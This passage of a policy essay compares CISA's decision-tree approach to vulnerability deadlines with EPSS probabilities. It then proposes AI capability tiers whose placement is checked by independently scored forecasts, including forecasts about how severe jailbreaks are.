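
The table takes account of both severity and likelihood without using a CVSS score or an EPSS probability. The question about control is a crude measure of severity. The other three questions concern how likely an attack is, and a KEV listing makes the requirement stricter in every case. Agencies also have to act within three days on some flaws with no known exploitation. So security still considers severity as well as likelihood. CISA uses observed attacks when it has them and otherwise relies on facts about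 the flaw and the system.

A decision tree is also easier to explain than EPSS. CERT/CC's *Related Vulnerability Management Systems* objects that the machine learning behind EPSS can't produce an explanation people can follow. An agency that misses a deadline under BOD 26-04 can see exactly which answers led to that deadline.

The directive has practical problems. Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers are exploiting before CISA lists them. The security company VulnCheck found that only 45.8% of CVE entries had the SSVC data that agencies need, so agencies must work out the rest themselves. The directive also doesn't help an agency with 500 flaws due in 14 days decide which to fix first.

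EPSS could provide that order, and CERT/CC shows how to put its probabilities into a tree. In its example, a probability above 90% counts as active exploitation, and one between 75% and 90% raises the exploitation rating by one category. But the lowest category covers everything below 30%, so this tree would treat most of the useful range of scores the same. CERT/CC lets users choose other categories, and the cost-loss rule is a better basis for choosing them than round numbers.

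A similar tree could work for jailbreaks. Officials might check whether anyone has used the jailbreak in a real attack, whether it is public, whether it works on many kinds of request, and whether it provides help that other models don't. They could often answer these questions sooner than they could estimate a probability of harm. In Anthropic's draft scale, points for breadth can make up for a lack of dangerous help. The tree would avoid this weakness because its designers would directly choose the response to each combination of answers.

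### Tiers that trigger action and forecasts that test them

AI evaluation could combine the two approaches by using tiers to decide what happens to each model and forecasts to test whether the tiers are in the right place. It would work like this:

1. A government sets a limit on risk, and experts use it to place the capability tiers, with a safety margin.
2. A developer that finds a model has reached a tier, or can't rule it out, applies the agreed safeguards at once.
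3. The developer and outside forecasters each publish probabilities for events that will be settled within months, and state which safeguards they assume.
4. An independent body scores the forecasts and publishes the results.
5. On fixed dates, the government reviews the tiers against those results.

The forecasts have to be about the assumptions behind a tier. Suppose the experts in the capability table assumed that 10% of novices with a level 2 model could complete a certain laboratory task. In a new trial, 30 out of 100 complete it. A result that high would be extremely unlikely if the assumption were right. If nothing else in the estimate changes, tripling the assumed success rate raises the risk that a level 2 model adds from 0.04 to at least 0.12 percentage points. That is over the limit of 0.1, so the tier should move from level 3 to level 2.

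Other suitable questions include how long outside testers will need to find a jailbreak that works on many kinds of request, and how many banned accounts will have used AI to move through a victim's network. The developer's own records would settle the second question, so someone independent would have to audit them. Some forecasts about weapons could reveal which step holds attackers back, so the scoring body could keep those questions secret and publish only the scores.

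Outside forecasters are essential because developers gain a lot from a low estimate. If a developer repeatedly gives lower probabilities than the outsiders and the events happen more often than it predicted, regulators have grounds to enlarge its safety margin. This check works for events with probabilities of 10% or 30%, where a modest number of outcomes can expose a bias, but not for a forecast of 0.03%.

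This design could still lead people to neglect rare catastrophes, because forecasters would focus on scorable questions. The cost-loss rule gives catastrophes full weight only if their estimated probability is roughly right, and a forecasting model trained on ordinary misuse may put it near zero. Regulators should therefore not relax a tier for catastrophic harm just because a few years have passed without a catastrophe. Evidence about the individual steps toward such harm could justify relaxing the tier, such as repeated trials showing that models at that level gave novices no meaningful help.
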